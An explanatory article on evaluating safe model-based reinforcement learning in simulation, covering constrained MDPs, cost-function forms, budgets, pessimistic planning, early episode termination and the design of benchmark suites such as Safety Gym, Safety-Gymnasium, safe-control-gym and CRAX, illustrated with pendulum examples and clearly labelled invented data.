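# Evaluating safe model-based reinforcement learning in simulation: constraint violations, regret and sample efficiency

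## The problem: learning to control a system without breaking its limits

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program called the learner observes the state of a system, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the system is performing. Over many attempts, the learner adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward. The designer needs a way to score behaviour but doesn't have to supply the correct actions in advance.

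Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a learner that does not yet know which actions do damage will try some of them. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep the learner within stated limits. Its model-based methods do this with a learned dynamics model, which is fitted to the learner's own data and predicts the system's next state. If the model predicts that an action would break a limit, the learner can discard the action without trying it. Researchers mostly test such methods in simulation, where breaking a limit does no physical damage and runs are easy to repeat.

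### A pendulum with a speed limit

The pendulum is about the simplest system on which all of this can go wrong. A rod hangs from a motorised pivot, and the task is to swing it upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to do this in one push, because of the torque limits in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), for example. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) allows only one sixth of the torque needed to lift the rod from the horizontal. The controller therefore has to rock the rod back and forth, moving it away from the goal to build up the energy to reach it.

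In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a standard simulated version, the learner observes the position of the rod's free end and the rod's angular speed, which the simulator keeps between −8 and 8. At each time step, the learner picks a torque between −2 and 2. The reward is −(θ² + 0.1 × speed² + 0.001 × torque²), where θ is the angle from upright, so the best possible reward is zero, for a rod standing still at the top with the motor idle. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts 200 steps, and the next one starts from a new random position. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

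*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits the rod's angular speed to 6, following earlier work. This limit conflicts with the task, because the rod reaches the top by building up speed at the bottom of the swing. A learner trained only to maximize return therefore has an incentive to exceed the limit.

To track this, the learner receives a second number at every step, the cost. The simplest cost is 1 if the rod is over the speed limit and 0 otherwise, so the episode cost is the number of time steps spent over the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the same per-step cost for simulated walking robots that exceed a set velocity.

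### The constraint, and what it leaves open

The usual formal description of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, possibly with some chance, and on nothing earlier. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected episode cost. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

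The number d is the budget, the largest expected episode cost that counts as safe. A person has to choose it.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to simply subtract a penalty for speeding from the reward. The first is that nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the learner. Suppose one policy earns a return of 95 with 30 steps over the limit, and another earns 76 with 3. With a penalty of λ per step over the limit, their scores are 95 − 30λ and 76 − 3λ, so the faster policy scores higher whenever λ is below about 0.70. Calculating that threshold requires knowing both policies' returns and violations, which are unknown at the start. If the penalty is too large, the learner may learn nothing. The second reason is that a fixed penalty, even a well-chosen one, shapes the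 final policy but does nothing to keep the learner safe during training.

The CMDP constraint limits only the expected total cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, but the cost in each of those ten episodes is four times the budget.

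Two stricter-sounding alternatives are common, and neither is just the CMDP constraint with a smaller budget.

A per-step constraint applies a threshold to every decision. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, stress that low cost at one step cannot then offset excess cost at another, as it can under the CMDP constraint. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy may meet its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. For example, a pendulum that speeds for 3 steps per episode satisfies a budget of 5 but violates a per-step speed limit three times.

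Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write a chance constraint as a requirement that the system stay in its safe set for the entire episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.1. They note that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. Two hypothetical pendulum policies show why, if each step over the speed limit has a cost of 1 and the budget for expected cost is 5 per episode. The first policy exceeds the speed limit for one step in every episode. Its expected cost of 1 is within the budget, but it violates the chance constraint because no episode is entirely safe. The second policy stays within the speed limit in nine episodes out of ten and exceeds it for all 100 steps of the tenth. It meets the chance constraint with δ = 0.1, but its expected cost of 10 is twice the budget.

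The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability, but the same limit does not carry over in reverse. A budget of 0.1 expected unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees at least a 90% chance of an episode with no unsafe steps, while a budget of 5 gives no such guarantee because a probability can never exceed 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this inequality as a conservative way of handling chance constraints.

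### Safe in the end, or safe all along

The constraint C(π) ≤ d applies to a single policy, but a learner runs a sequence of policies, with πₙ in episode n, and only the last is the finished controller. Safety throughout learning requires C(πₙ) ≤ d in every episode, starting with the first, while a safe final policy only requires the constraint to hold for the last one.

The second requirement is far harder to meet. According to Mestres and colleagues, several of the best-known algorithms for constrained problems generally do not guarantee it, however well they work in practice. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as distinctive because a learner may perform below its best while it learns but has to be safe in every episode. A controller can improve after poor early returns, but if it wrecks a motor in the third episode, later learning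 cannot undo the damage.

Constraint violations in a simulator matter when the simulated pendulum stands in for a physical system that the learner will one day have to practise on, where a violation could wreck a motor. Ray and colleagues expected training on physical systems to become more common, because some settings, especially those involving people, are too complex to simulate well. If the plan is to train entirely in simulation and deploy only the finished policy, violations during training seem harmless.

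Strict safety from the first episode also requires prior knowledge, because a learner that knows nothing about the system cannot tell a safe first action from a dangerous one. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes a set of policies already known to be safe. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough initial model, accurate enough to certify at least one safe policy. Even so, their guarantee covers only expected episode cost, and they list per-step safety for general policies on complex systems as future work.

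### The model-based loop

A model-based learner repeats a short cycle. On the pendulum it goes like this:

1. Collect data. The learner runs a policy for one episode and records, for every step, the angle, the speed, the torque and the angle and speed that followed.
2. Fit the model. From these records it estimates a function that takes the present state and torque and returns the next state.
3. Plan. It generates many candidate sequences of torques, runs each through the model, and adds up the predicted rewards and costs. It keeps the sequence with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost stays within the budget. Some methods train a policy on model-generated episodes instead, to the same end.
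4. Act. It applies the plan to the system itself for an episode.
5. Refit. The new records join the old ones, the model improves, and the cycle returns to planning.

The evaluation involves two simulations. One is the simulator, which stands in for the real pendulum and whose inner workings the learner cannot see. The other is the model that the learner builds. Breaking the speed limit counts as a violation only when it happens in the simulator, because the model's output is only a prediction.

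In the second step, the learner needs both a prediction and an estimate of how far to trust it. Two kinds of model are common. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For each state and action it gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past data and grows with distance from them. It works well on small systems, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. For larger systems, researchers tend to use an ensemble, which is several neural networks trained to predict the same thing. The networks disagree more where data are sparse, so the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of model uncertainty, the part of the prediction error that more data would remove. Vignola and colleagues use 30 sampled models with Gaussian processes and find that five networks are enough for an ensemble.

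A model can let a learner predict a violation without first causing one. A model-free learner has no predictor of the next state and adjusts its policy, or an estimate of future reward and cost, directly from what happened. It will generally need some episodes of speeding to learn that full torque near the bottom of the swing causes it. A model-based learner can learn from slow swings how much speed a given torque adds per step, then apply that relation to a rod moving at 5.8 and predict that one more push will take it past 6. Wendl and colleagues use this ability in a learner that explores potentially unsafe behaviour only inside the model.

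This argument shows only that violations might be avoidable, because the model may be wrong about the states that matter most for safety. The learner has not visited those states because it has been avoiding them, so the model has the least data there. A planner that looks for high return will readily find plans that appear safe only because the model is wrong.

### Pessimism about cost

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means judging a plan by the highest cost that is plausible given the data. Suppose five plausible models of the pendulum forecast costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 for the same plan, with a budget of 5. The average forecast is 4, so a learner that uses the average accepts the plan. A pessimistic learner rejects it because the highest forecast is 8. After another episode of data, the five forecasts might be 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the pessimistic learner would then accept the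 same plan. The learner becomes less cautious as its uncertainty shrinks, so nobody has to schedule the change.

In symbols, let F be the set of all models whose predictions lie within β standard deviations of the mean prediction everywhere, with β large enough that the true system is in F with high probability. The pessimistic constraint is:

the maximum of C(π, f) over all models f in F must be at most d,

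where C(π, f) is the expected episode cost of π if f were the true system. If the true system is in F, its cost cannot exceed the maximum, and the policy is safe. The whole guarantee hangs on that "if". For Gaussian processes, theorems back it under assumptions about how smooth the system is. For ensembles nothing comparable holds, and Vignola and colleagues call their own neural version an empirical heuristic. Five networks can agree with one another and all be wrong.

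Finding the exact maximum is usually intractable, so practical methods approximate it. Vignola and colleagues sample a finite number of models and require the plan to stay within a slightly tightened budget on each. Wendl and colleagues plan on the mean prediction alone but add a penalty proportional to σ to each step's cost, to discourage plans that enter unfamiliar states. They pair this with a prior policy, a cautious controller available before learning begins. At each step, the learner adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the prior policy takes over after the proposed action. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over immediately. For example, if the pendulum has already spent 2 steps over the limit, the forecast is 4 more and the budget is 5, the prior policy takes over.

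A pessimistic learner runs only plans it can already certify as safe, so it may never gather the data needed to certify better ones. As and colleagues therefore begin with a phase in which the learner explores without regard to the task. It uses only policies it estimates to be safe and seeks out the states where its model is most uncertain.

They tested this on the pendulum swing-up with a Gaussian process and ten episodes of learning. The pessimistic version stayed within the limit, while the same algorithm planning on the mean prediction alone broke it, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. However, the pessimistic version's caution left it with a lower final return than the other two. Vignola and colleagues ran the same task five times independently and also found that using the mean prediction alone led to violations. Their own method had none and came close to the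 best achievable return.

Older studies had similar results. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a controller learned to swing up a pendulum under tight angle limits in eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without a violation. A model-based filter altered any torque it could not certify as safe, and it intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits. *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) reports that model-free methods needed at least ten times as much interaction as model-based ones on two small tasks, and had higher safety costs. These results are encouraging, but they come from the methods' developers and from systems with only a few state variables.

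### Three learners

The invented data below illustrate what an evaluation has to decide, using numbers small enough to check by hand. They describe a pendulum with 100-step episodes, a cost of 1 for every step over the speed limit, and a budget of d = 5. Unlike Gymnasium's reward, the reward here runs from 0 to 1 per step, so returns are positive. The best policy that respects the budget has a return of 80. The system is deterministic and every episode starts from the same position, so a single episode gives the exact expected return and expected cost of any deterministic policy.

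Learner A is model-based and constrained. Learner B, the baseline, is the same program without the constraint. Learner C is model-free and constrained. Each has ten episodes.

| Episode | A: return | A: cost | B: return | B: cost | C: return | C: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 14 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 70 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| 4 | 50 | 4 | 85 | 30 | 22 | 4 |
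| 5 | 60 | 3 | 90 | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| 6 | 65 | 5 | 95 | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| 7 | 70 | 4 | 95 | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| 8 | 74 | 3 | 95 | 30 | 38 | 4 |
| 9 | 76 | 4 | 95 | 30 | 42 | 4 |
| 10 | 76 | 3 | 95 | 30 | 46 | 4 |

B passes 80 by the fourth episode only because it ignores the limit. A's accident in the third episode, with a cost of 12, is what one would expect from a model that is overconfident after two episodes of data. C has no such accident, which shows that a model-free learner can be safe if it starts out cautious and changes slowly. However, C is still far below 80 after ten episodes.

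Which learner did best depends on the measure. B had the highest return in the last episode. C is the only choice if no episode may go over budget, and A is probably the best choice if the goal is a good and safe controller at the end. The answer may change again if we compare the learners by cost rate (total cost divided by total steps) or regret (the total return each learner gave up compared with the best safe policy).

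## Choosing the simulated system and writing its cost function

Before running a learner, researchers must decide which system to simulate, what counts as a violation, how much cost to allow and when an episode ends. Most adopt these decisions from a suite, a ready-made package of simulated tasks with rewards and costs already written. These decisions can reverse a ranking. For example, changing the cost function can change which of the same two pendulum runs looks safer.

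### The system

A small system is useful because an evaluator can compute a nearly optimal safe policy for it. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, the angle and the speed. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives a grid of 10,000 cells, on which a program that knows the equations of motion can find such a policy. The same division gives 100 million cells for four state variables and a trillion for six, so the method soon becomes impractical. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite in which a humanoid robot observes 376 numbers at every step. Nobody can compute the robot's best safe policy on a grid, so the evaluator has to use the best return that any safe learner has reached as the reference.

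A designer can also build a task around a known optimum. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) does this with Circle2D, in which a point moves across a plane for up to 50 steps. The reward rises as the point nears the centre of a circle, but entering the circle incurs a cost, so the most rewarding position is off limits. With later rewards slightly discounted, the best feasible return is about −11 to −12, depending on the level and the starting position. An evaluator can therefore tell that a learner that settles at −20 is well below the best feasible return.

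The next step up from the pendulum is the cart-pole, a pole hinged on a cart that the controller pushes left or right along a track. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) places three limits on the system at once. The cart must stay on a stretch of the track, its acceleration must stay below a maximum, and the pole must not turn too fast when it is nearly upright. Having several limits means the task can show whether a learner keeps one by breaking another, which can't be tested on a pendulum with a single speed limit.

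Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, add two simplified quadrotors, drones with four propellers. One moves only up and down, and its height z obeys

z̈ = T/m − g,

where z̈ is the upward acceleration, T the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. This system is linear, so control theory supplies the optimal controller directly as long as no limits apply and the objective is quadratic. That makes it a good check on the evaluator's own code. The other quadrotor also moves sideways, and tilts by an angle θ to do so:

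sideways acceleration = sin θ × (T₁ + T₂)/m

upward acceleration = cos θ × (T₁ + T₂)/m − g

Tilting a drone reduces its lift, so fast sideways flight can conflict with a minimum height constraint. The learner has to anticipate this conflict, because a drone that is already tilted and sinking needs time to level out.

Unlike these systems, navigation tasks require the learner to cope with surroundings it has not seen before. In Safety Gym, the suite that Ray and colleagues released, a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. A simulated lidar reports the distance to nearby objects in each direction. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through at a cost, vases move when touched, pillars stay put, and "gremlins" move on their own. Gremlins are probably the hardest for a model-based learner to handle, because its model has to predict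 their motion as well as the robot's.

Walking robots add variables and make failures harder to interpret, because a four-legged robot that fails a safety task may have failed to learn safety or failed to learn to walk. Safety Gym's three robots help to separate these causes: Point turns and drives on a plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Safety Gym also includes nine tasks with no hazards, so an evaluator can first check whether a learner can do the task. Ray and colleagues found that constrained methods struggled with Doggo, although unconstrained methods learned to walk and constrained ones made progress with the simpler Point robot.

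The simulated system includes the learner's observations, and model-based learners are sensitive to these because they have to predict the next one. *SafeDreamer* (2023) tests a model-based method on five navigation tasks, using both forward and rear camera views and a state representation changed to make model learning easier. All methods ran under the same settings, so the comparison is fair, but the scores are not comparable with those from the standard version of these tasks.

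### The cost function

Three forms of cost are common. Let v be the speed at a given step and τ the limit.

The indicator cost is the one from the previous section: 1 if v > τ and 0 otherwise.

The hinge cost is max(0, v − τ). It is zero up to the limit and then grows in proportion to the excess.

The penetration-depth cost for a forbidden zone of radius r is max(0, 1 − d/r), where d is the robot's distance from the zone's centre. It rises from 0 at the edge to 1 at the centre. Some tasks square this cost. In the Pathway task of Tomilin and colleagues, a walking robot has to place its feet between hazards, and squaring makes the cost of grazing a hazard's edge much lower than the cost of stepping in the middle.

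Two invented pendulum runs show how much the choice matters. The speed limit is 6, as before. The Steady run exceeds it for two steps at the bottom of each of five swings, at a speed of 6.2. The Spike run exceeds it once, for four steps, at speeds of 6.5, 7, 7 and 6.5. For the depth cost, the speeds from 6 to 8 form a forbidden zone with its centre at 8, the simulator's maximum, and a radius of 2.

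| Cost per step | Formula | Steady: episode cost | Spike: episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if v > 6, otherwise 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Hinge | max(0, v − 6) | 2 | 3 |
| Squared depth | [max(0, 1 − (8 − v)/2)]² | 0.1 | 0.625 |

By the indicator, Steady is two and a half times as bad as Spike. By the hinge, Spike is one and a half times as bad as Steady, and by the squared depth more than six times. (Without the square, the depth cost here would just be half the hinge cost, and would add nothing.)

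The right form of the cost depends on the damage the limit is meant to prevent. If every step above the limit wears the motor equally, an indicator cost is right. If the damage grows with the excess, as when a faster impact does more harm, a hinge or squared cost is more accurate. The indicator is also easy to interpret, because an episode cost of 10 means ten unsafe steps.

The indicator also has a drawback for a model-based learner, because a small prediction error near the limit can cause a large error in cost. If the model predicts a speed of 5.95 and the true speed is 6.05, the predicted cost is 0 and the actual cost is 1. With a hinge, the error in cost would be only 0.05. However, a hinge can allow small violations to continue throughout an episode. A pendulum that held a speed of 6.05 for all 100 steps would have a total hinge cost of 5, just within a budget of 5, despite breaking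 the limit at every step. Its indicator cost would be 100, so a budget chosen for one form of cost can't be reused for the other.

The cost function must also define how to combine violations that occur in the same step. A robot that touches two hazards at once might incur a cost of 2 or of 1. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of obstacle along with a combined one, and Ray and colleagues used a combined cost of 1 for any unsafe step in their experiments. Tomilin and colleagues sum the costs over hazards in their Goal and Push tasks. An evaluator who saves the raw speeds and distances from every run can later recompute the cost in another form without retraining.

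### The budget, and whether it binds

Safety Gym leaves the budget to the user, but its own experiments used d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, and many later studies copied it. With an indicator cost, this budget allows a robot to be unsafe 2.5% of the time. The same budget is stricter in longer episodes. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, uses it for episodes of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps, which allows 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the time. Tomilin and colleagues use it for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps, which would allow 12.5% down to 1.25% if every unsafe step cost 1. In Circle2D the budget is 5 out of 50 steps. None of these budgets comes from an analysis of what a real robot could tolerate, so they are useful for comparing learners but of little use for judging whether a learner is safe enough to use.

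Where violations are rare events, the budget has to be much smaller. In Gronauer's Gather tasks, a robot collects apples and avoids bombs, and the budget is 0.2 per episode. If touching a bomb adds 1 to the cost, the budget allows an average of one touch every five episodes. At least 80% of episodes must then have no touches, by the inequality in the previous section.

A budget tests a learner only if the constraint is binding, meaning that it changes the best policy. A simple check is to run a learner that ignores cost and see whether it exceeds the budget. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained learners for this reason. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used model-free method with no safety mechanism, on 26 tasks. It exceeded the budget on all of them, with costs from 1.31 to 38.42 times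 the limit. Gronauer got a similar result with another unconstrained method on all 16 of his tasks, where costs were 2.47 to 38.9 times the budget.

In CRAX, unconstrained PPO stayed within the cost budget of 25 on two of the eight tasks at Level 1, the easiest of three levels. Its mean episode cost was 20.2 on Humanoid Height, where a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and 15.0 on Walker Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues point out that the budget is not binding on these tasks, and that the methods differ only in return. These two tasks account for PPO's entire 25% safety score at Level 1. On Humanoid Height, PPO even has the highest return of any safe method, although it ignores cost. On Walker Pathway, it also stayed within the budget at Level 2, with a cost of 21.8, and exceeded it only at Level 3.

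The test depends on how good the unconstrained learner is. When Tomilin and colleagues ran soft actor-critic, another model-free method, on Humanoid Height at Level 1, it exceeded the budget that PPO had stayed within. A learner may stay within the budget only because it is too weak at the task to exceed it, so trying more than one learner is safer.

To show that the constraint binds, the evaluator should also check that the unconstrained learner earned more than the best safe one, because a poor learner can exceed the budget by running into hazards without gaining any return. On the Point Push task in Safety-Gymnasium, PPO's cost was 2.31 times the budget, yet one constrained method stayed within the budget and earned 5.3 times PPO's return. PPO was probably bad at pushing the box, so its violations there are not evidence that safety and return conflict. In the three-learner example, Learner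 B meets both conditions, since its final cost is 30 against a budget of 5 and its return of 95 is higher than the best safe policy's 80.

If the constraint doesn't bind, the usual remedy is a smaller budget or a stricter limit. It also helps to run several budgets, because a single one can't show how return changes as the constraint tightens. Tomilin and colleagues trained one constrained method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 and found that tightening the budget by 10 reduced return much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

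### Difficulty levels

Learners can't be compared on a suite where they all fail because every task is hard, or all succeed because every task is easy. Most suites therefore have several levels of difficulty, but what gets harder from one level to the next varies between suites.

Some levels only tighten the limit. In CRAX's Velocity task, the speed limit is 1, 0.75 or 0.5 times the speed that an unconstrained robot of the same build reaches, which for the humanoid means 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second. In Humanoid Height, the permitted height of the robot's centre of mass falls from 1.30 to 1.15 and then 1.00 metres. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues provide a continuous setting for the same purpose, a "safety coefficient" between 0 (hardest to satisfy) and 1 (easiest). This kind of level is the cleanest for studying safety because the system and the task stay the same.

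Safety Gym adds obstacles instead. Level 0 has none that incur a cost, Level 1 has some, and Level 2 is crowded. Circle2D changes the forbidden region. At Level 0 the point cannot enter it, and any attempt incurs a cost of 1 and is undone by the simulator. At Level 1 the point can enter and continue collecting reward inside. Levels 2 and 3 add notches to the edge of the region, where a learner can get close to the centre without incurring a cost but then get stuck, even though there is a better notch elsewhere. These levels test exploration, because a cautious learner may stay in the first notch it finds and appear safe while losing a good deal of return.

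A higher level can also make the task harder without changing the constraint. In CRAX's Push task, the robot pushes a block towards a goal, and the goal moves at speeds of 0.3 and 0.6 in the higher levels. This change doesn't involve the hazards, so a drop in return from Level 1 to Level 3 is a poor measure of how well a learner handles danger.

### Randomisation

If every episode starts in the same way, a learner can memorise one safe route. Ray and colleagues therefore rearrange the goals and obstacles at the start of every episode, so that the learner has to learn to avoid hazards in general. In the deterministic three-learner example, a single episode gives a policy's exact expected cost. Random layouts make each episode's cost a noisy measure, because almost any policy will look safe when there are few hazards near the goal, so the evaluator has to average over many episodes. The average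 can also hide the fact that a policy does well on open floors and badly on crowded ones. Ray and colleagues do not divide the layouts into training and test sets, but their software allows it, and an evaluator who wants to know how a learner behaves in unfamiliar surroundings should do so.

A simulation can randomise the physics separately from the layout. Yuan and colleagues let the user draw the system's masses and lengths at random, add noise or sudden jolts to the controller's commands and sensor readings, and apply outside forces such as wind. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues go furthest, varying the length of the cart-pole's pole from one episode to the next, within 0.9 to 1.1 times its normal length at the mildest setting and 0.3 to 3.0 times at the harshest. In one version the length drifts upward over many episodes and then resets, to simulate equipment that wears out and is replaced.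 They also simulate sensors that drop out or stick at their last value.

These disturbances are a hard test of the pessimism described earlier, which relies on more data to shrink the model uncertainty. If the pole's length changes every episode and the learner cannot observe it, more data will not remove the resulting error. A learner that treats the average dynamics as the true dynamics will become confident too soon. An evaluator could test for this by training the same learner with fixed and with varying physics, then comparing violations late in training, when the model has plenty of data in both cases.

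### When an episode ends

Many simulated tasks end an episode early when something goes wrong. In one version of the cart-pole task in safe-control-gym, the learner receives a reward of 1 for every step with the pole upright, and the episode ends once the pole tilts past a set angle. In CRAX, episodes for most walking robots end when the torso leaves a "healthy" range of heights, usually because the robot has fallen.

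Ending episodes early distorts the measured cost. Suppose a pendulum policy exceeds the speed limit in 30 of an episode's 100 steps, first at step 20. If the episode runs to the end, its indicator cost is 30, well over the budget of 5. If the episode ends at the first violation, the cost is 1. Since no episode can then cost more than 1, every policy meets the budget. The cost rate also falls, from 30/100 = 0.30 to 1/20 = 0.05.

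Ending an episode early also distorts the return, in a direction that depends on the sign of the reward. When rewards are positive, it removes future reward and so adds a penalty for violations, even for a learner that is supposed to ignore cost. When rewards are negative, as in Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, it raises the return. A learner that loses 5 points per step scores −1,000 over a full episode of 200 steps, but only −100 if it ends the episode at step 20 by speeding. Maximising return will therefore teach it to speed.

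There are a few ways to handle episodes that end at a violation. The simplest is to let the episode continue, which works for a speed limit but makes little sense for a robot that has fallen over. Another is to add a large cost for the ending itself, as Tomilin and colleagues do when a robot falls in the Pathway task. A third is to keep the early ending and change the budget. If every episode ends at its first violation and the cost is an indicator, the episode cost is either 0 or 1, and its expected value equals the probability of a violation. A budget of 0.1 is then a chance constraint with δ = 0.1. This is a good test, but budgets of 5 or 25 were meant for a different one.

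Whichever rule applies, it must be the same for every learner in a comparison. The results should include the average episode length next to the average cost, because a low cost from short episodes is a warning sign.

### The suites compared

The table sets out how the main suites differ in construction.

| Suite | Described by | Systems | Form of cost | Budget | What can change between episodes |
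|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Ray and colleagues | Three navigating robots, 18 constrained tasks | Indicator | 25 in 1,000 steps | Layout |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Ji and colleagues | Navigating and walking robots, robot hands, teams | Mostly indicator | 25 | Layout |
| safe-control-gym | Yuan and colleagues | Cart-pole, two quadrotors | Limits on every step | None | Start, masses, lengths, disturbances |
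| Real-World RL suite | Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Cart-pole, three walking robots | Indicator, several limits | None; violations counted | Physics, noise, sensor faults |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Gronauer | Ball, car, drone and four-legged robot, 16 tasks | Cost for contact, leaving a zone or speeding | 25, 10 or 0.2 | Layout |
| Circle2D | Eckel and colleagues | Point on a plane | Indicator | 5 in 50 steps | Starting position |
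| CRAX | Tomilin and colleagues | Eight robots, eight tasks | Indicator, hinge and depth | 25 in 200 to 2,000 steps | Goals and hazards |

For a new model-based learner, safe-control-gym is the natural next step after the pendulum. It is the only one of these suites that gives the learner the equations of motion, the cost and the constraints in symbolic form, so a planner can use them directly. The evaluator can also supply deliberately wrong equations and test whether the learner corrects them. Its constraints are the per-step kind described in the previous section, c(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step, where x is the state and u the action. An evaluator who wants a violation budget has to set one and count the violations.

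Safety Gym is a poor choice for new experiments, although it remains the reference point for much of the published work. It depends on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and Ji and colleagues report that mujoco-py's updates and support stopped after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium connects to MuJoCo directly and adds more robots and kinds of task. Tomilin and colleagues still described it in 2026 as the most widely used suite for safe continuous control. Gronauer built his suite on a free simulator because MuJoCo was proprietary at the time, but MuJoCo has since become open source. He scored safety only at the end of training, but his learning curves also show the cost during training, and none of the methods he tested completed training without a violation.

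CRAX's main advantage is speed. It runs thousands of copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor, and on three tasks that both suites offer, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. This matters a lot for model-free methods, which Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps each. It matters less for a learner that needs only ten episodes of a pendulum task, or 2,000 steps, because it spends most of its time fitting the model and planning. Tomilin and colleagues left model-based methods to future work, so their study has no scores to compare a new model-based method with.

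### Simulator fidelity

Two simulators can give different results for the same robot, so Tomilin and colleagues compared theirs with Safety-Gymnasium. They chose Ant Velocity, in which a four-legged robot runs as fast as it can while staying below 2.62 metres per second, because both suites use the same robot and limit. In each suite, they trained a version of PPO that raises the penalty on cost when cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. They did ten runs of 2 million steps per suite, with 1,000-step episodes and a cost budget of 25.

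In both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, the return reached about 3,000 and the cost fluctuated around the budget by the end of training. The return levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and CRAX's runs overshot the budget less. At the start, the return was about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium, because the two suites keep the robot's actions within bounds in different ways, and Safety-Gymnasium incurs a large penalty for effort before the bounds apply.

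This comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulators. They calculate contact between the robot and the ground differently, but the two versions of PPO also had different networks and optimiser settings, and Tomilin and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check. Still, learning speed differed nearly twofold between two versions of the same method on what was meant to be the same task. Anyone who compares one learner's speed from a CRAX study with another's from a Safety-Gymnasium study could mistake a gap of that size for progress, and the same applies to violations during training. Both learners therefore have to run in the same simulator, preferably with the same supporting code. On the other tasks the two suites share, even the final scores are not comparable, because the CRAX versions are deliberately harder.

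The gap between a simulator and a physical machine is a bigger worry, and comparing simulators cannot measure it. Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them, and Ji and colleagues warn that their results may transfer poorly to complex real applications. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained controllers under normal conditions, then changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of a pole or the friction of a foot on the ground. In many cases the controller failed completely. They measured lost return, not violations, but a robot that no longer responds as it did in training is unlikely to stay within its limits. Repeating the final evaluation with slightly altered masses and lengths takes little extra work and would show whether a controller is this fragile.

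### Whether the cost measures the right thing

Such a test measures safety only through a cost function that a person wrote. Suppose sudden reversals of torque, rather than high speed, do the most damage to the pendulum's motor. A learner could then keep the speed below 6 in every episode and record a cost of zero, but still wreck the motor.

Safety Gym's Level 1 Goal task has a vase on the floor, but the cost function doesn't penalize hitting it, so a robot that knocks it over can still score as perfectly safe. Safety Gym's designers left this penalty out deliberately, but designers of real systems leave things out by accident. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that people often take safety constraints on real systems for granted and never write them down.

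Ray and colleagues discuss a general objection to constrained reinforcement learning, which is that constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere. Critics argue that it is hard to write a reward function that captures what people want, and that learners are good at exploiting the mistakes. A constrained learner also needs a cost function, and a mistake in that can make it unsafe too.

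Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with the main alternative, learning what people want from human data such as demonstrations or judgements, because the techniques that learn a reward function from such data can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating desired behaviour from forbidden behaviour makes the problem easier by narrowing the range of possibilities the learner has to search. Prohibitions should also carry over from one task to another better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product gives little guidance on assembling the next.

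The argument about carrying over is plausible and gives a good reason to keep cost and reward separate, but Ray and colleagues offer it as a conjecture and do not test it. It also doesn't answer the main part of the objection. A cost function learned from people can have gaps, just as a handwritten one can, and a learner that scores zero on it is only as safe as the function is complete.

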